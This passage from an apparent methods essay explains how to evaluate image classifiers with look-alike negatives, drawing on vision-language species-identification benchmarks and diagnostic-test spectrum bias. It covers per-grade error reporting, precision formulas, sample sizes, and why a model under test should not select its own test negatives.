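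Other designers avoid taking all their wrong options from the top of the similarity ranking. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on satellite and aerial images, takes them from the middle, and experts revise any that are too ambiguous. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) sorts the candidates into groups and takes the option most similar to the image from each, which keeps the options varied. Either method can produce a sensible general test but may leave out the one look-alike that matters on the lake.

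Removing the answer options makes the task much harder. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models for the common names of organisms. The models averaged 64.5% with four options from the same taxonomic class, but 3.9% on the same photographs without options. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because an open answer had to match the expected name exactly. Geigle and colleagues point out that "dog", "spitz" and "keeshond" can all be correct for one photograph.

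#### When resemblance points the wrong way

Rayeed and colleagues also asked whether two photographs showed the same individual animal, using three kinds of pairs. In easy pairs, photographs of the same animal looked alike and photographs of different animals did not. In hard pairs, photographs of different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal did not. Random pairs were chosen without regard to appearance.

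They scored the answers with

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of same-animal pairs that the model calls the same, $F$ is the share of different-animal pairs that it calls the same, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that guesses has a $d'$ of 0.

On Grevy's zebras, a specialist program called MegaDescriptor scored 2.06 on easy pairs, 0.73 on random pairs and −0.97 on hard pairs. Seventeen of the 18 vision-language models also scored below zero on hard pairs. A negative score means that the answers followed resemblance, which was misleading in these pairs. These scores don't predict accuracy in the field, where resemblance usually helps somewhat. The negatives aren't the only cause of the low scores, because the same-animal pairs also became harder.

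### Healthy controls in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They can compare people known to have a disease with healthy volunteers, or they can test everyone who arrives at a clinic with symptoms that suggest the disease. Many of the clinic patients without the disease have another illness that resembles it, so they are nearer negatives than healthy volunteers.

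*Systematic reviews of evaluations of diagnostic and screening tests* reports that studies with separately recruited groups, such as patients and healthy controls, overestimated accuracy. The size of the effect comes from a comparison of 218 test evaluations, which used the diagnostic odds ratio:

$$\text{DOR}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}\times\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

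The diagnostic odds ratio combines a test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The ratio was three times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. If the true ratio is a third of that, 27, and the sensitivity is still 90%, then the specificity is only 75%. The test would wrongly flag 25% of people without the disease instead of 10%.

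A later analysis of 487 studies found a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Severe cases are also easier to detect, so the healthy controls don't explain the whole difference.

For the classifier on the lake, replacing far negatives with near ones reduces the ratio by a factor of 111, from about 19,000 to 171. The reduction is probably smaller in the medical case, because healthy people resemble patients far more than images of kitchens resemble images of grebes.

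Healthy controls do not always inflate measured accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) combines nine studies of a laboratory test, four of which included people whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Leaving those four out did not materially change the estimated accuracy, but the remaining five left a wide margin of error, so a moderate effect is still possible. The test detects genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium, which may explain why patients with other spinal diseases seem no harder to identify as negative than the other controls. A bird classifier that used the bill mark might be similarly unaffected by look-alikes.

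Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test performs differently in different populations. When a test moves from a high-risk group to a low-risk one, its sensitivity typically falls and its specificity rises. Its error rates therefore depend on the population tested, as does its precision.

### Reporting results by grade

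A report should give the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly accepts in each grade, along with the share of targets it finds. Readers can then calculate the precision for their own mixture. If $\pi$ is the share of targets among all photographs, $r$ the share of targets found, $w_g$ the share of all photographs that belong to grade $g$, and $a_g$ the share of that grade wrongly accepted, then

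$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+\sum_g w_g a_g}$$

Results on near negatives should also be reported separately for each species, because an average can hide a single bad pair. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) reports accuracy of 37 to 44% for species and 77 to 80% for orders. Accuracy for the mule deer was only 3.1%, because it was confused with another deer of the same genus. Accuracy for the aardvark was also low, at 17.1%, but the wrong answers were scattered over unrelated animals. More photographs of one look-alike might help with the deer, but probably not with the aardvark. Results for species absent from training should also be listed separately, and results for written tests should include the score a model gets without the images.

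#### How many photographs each grade needs

Each rate should come with the number of photographs used to measure it. If the classifier accepts 30 of 300 plain-billed birds, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. On a lake where look-alikes make up 5% of the photographs, the precision could then be between about 55% and 68%.

Far negatives need a larger sample because errors on them are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 far negatives would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to distinguish that rate from 0.5%. At 0.5%, the 9,400 far negatives on the lake would produce 47 false alarms, almost as many as the look-alikes do. Testing on 10,000 far negatives would produce about 10 false alarms at 0.1% and 50 at 0.5%.

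#### The mixture in use

The shares $w_g$ have to come from the place where the classifier will be used. The group could label a random sample of photographs from its cameras and count how many show a plain-billed bird. It should repeat this in different seasons, since migration can change the shares. Until it knows the shares, it can report the precision for several plausible values, as in the table for the lake.

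A random sample may contain too few marked birds to measure how many the classifier finds. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, had this problem with hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they had to recruit children with and without it separately. They note that such a study can't directly estimate predictive values, which include the medical equivalent of precision. The group can also collect marked birds separately, but it must then calculate precision using the natural proportion of marked birds rather than the proportion in its test set.

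#### Who selects the test negatives

The model under test should not select its own test negatives. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly accept 10% of plain-billed birds, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test negatives are the birds that the first classifier wrongly accepted, its measured error rate on them will be 100% and the second's will be 10%, even though the two are equally accurate on plain-billed birds as a whole.

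Torralba and Efros discussed a proposal to find hard negatives with a few standard algorithms and have people remove any that were actually positives. They warned that the resulting dataset would be biased against those algorithms.

Choosing the negatives with a model outside the comparison reduces the bias. Kisel and colleagues used EVA-02 for this, and Geigle and colleagues used a CLIP model whose image encoder was not part of any model they tested. But related models can make the same mistakes. Geigle and colleagues found that the accuracy of three vision-language models was close to chance on the ImageNet photographs that the underlying CLIP model got wrong.

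The group can avoid the problem by drawing its near test negatives at random from photographs that experts have confirmed show plain-billed birds, and setting them aside before training the first classifier. The false alarms it later mines from other photographs belong in the training set.
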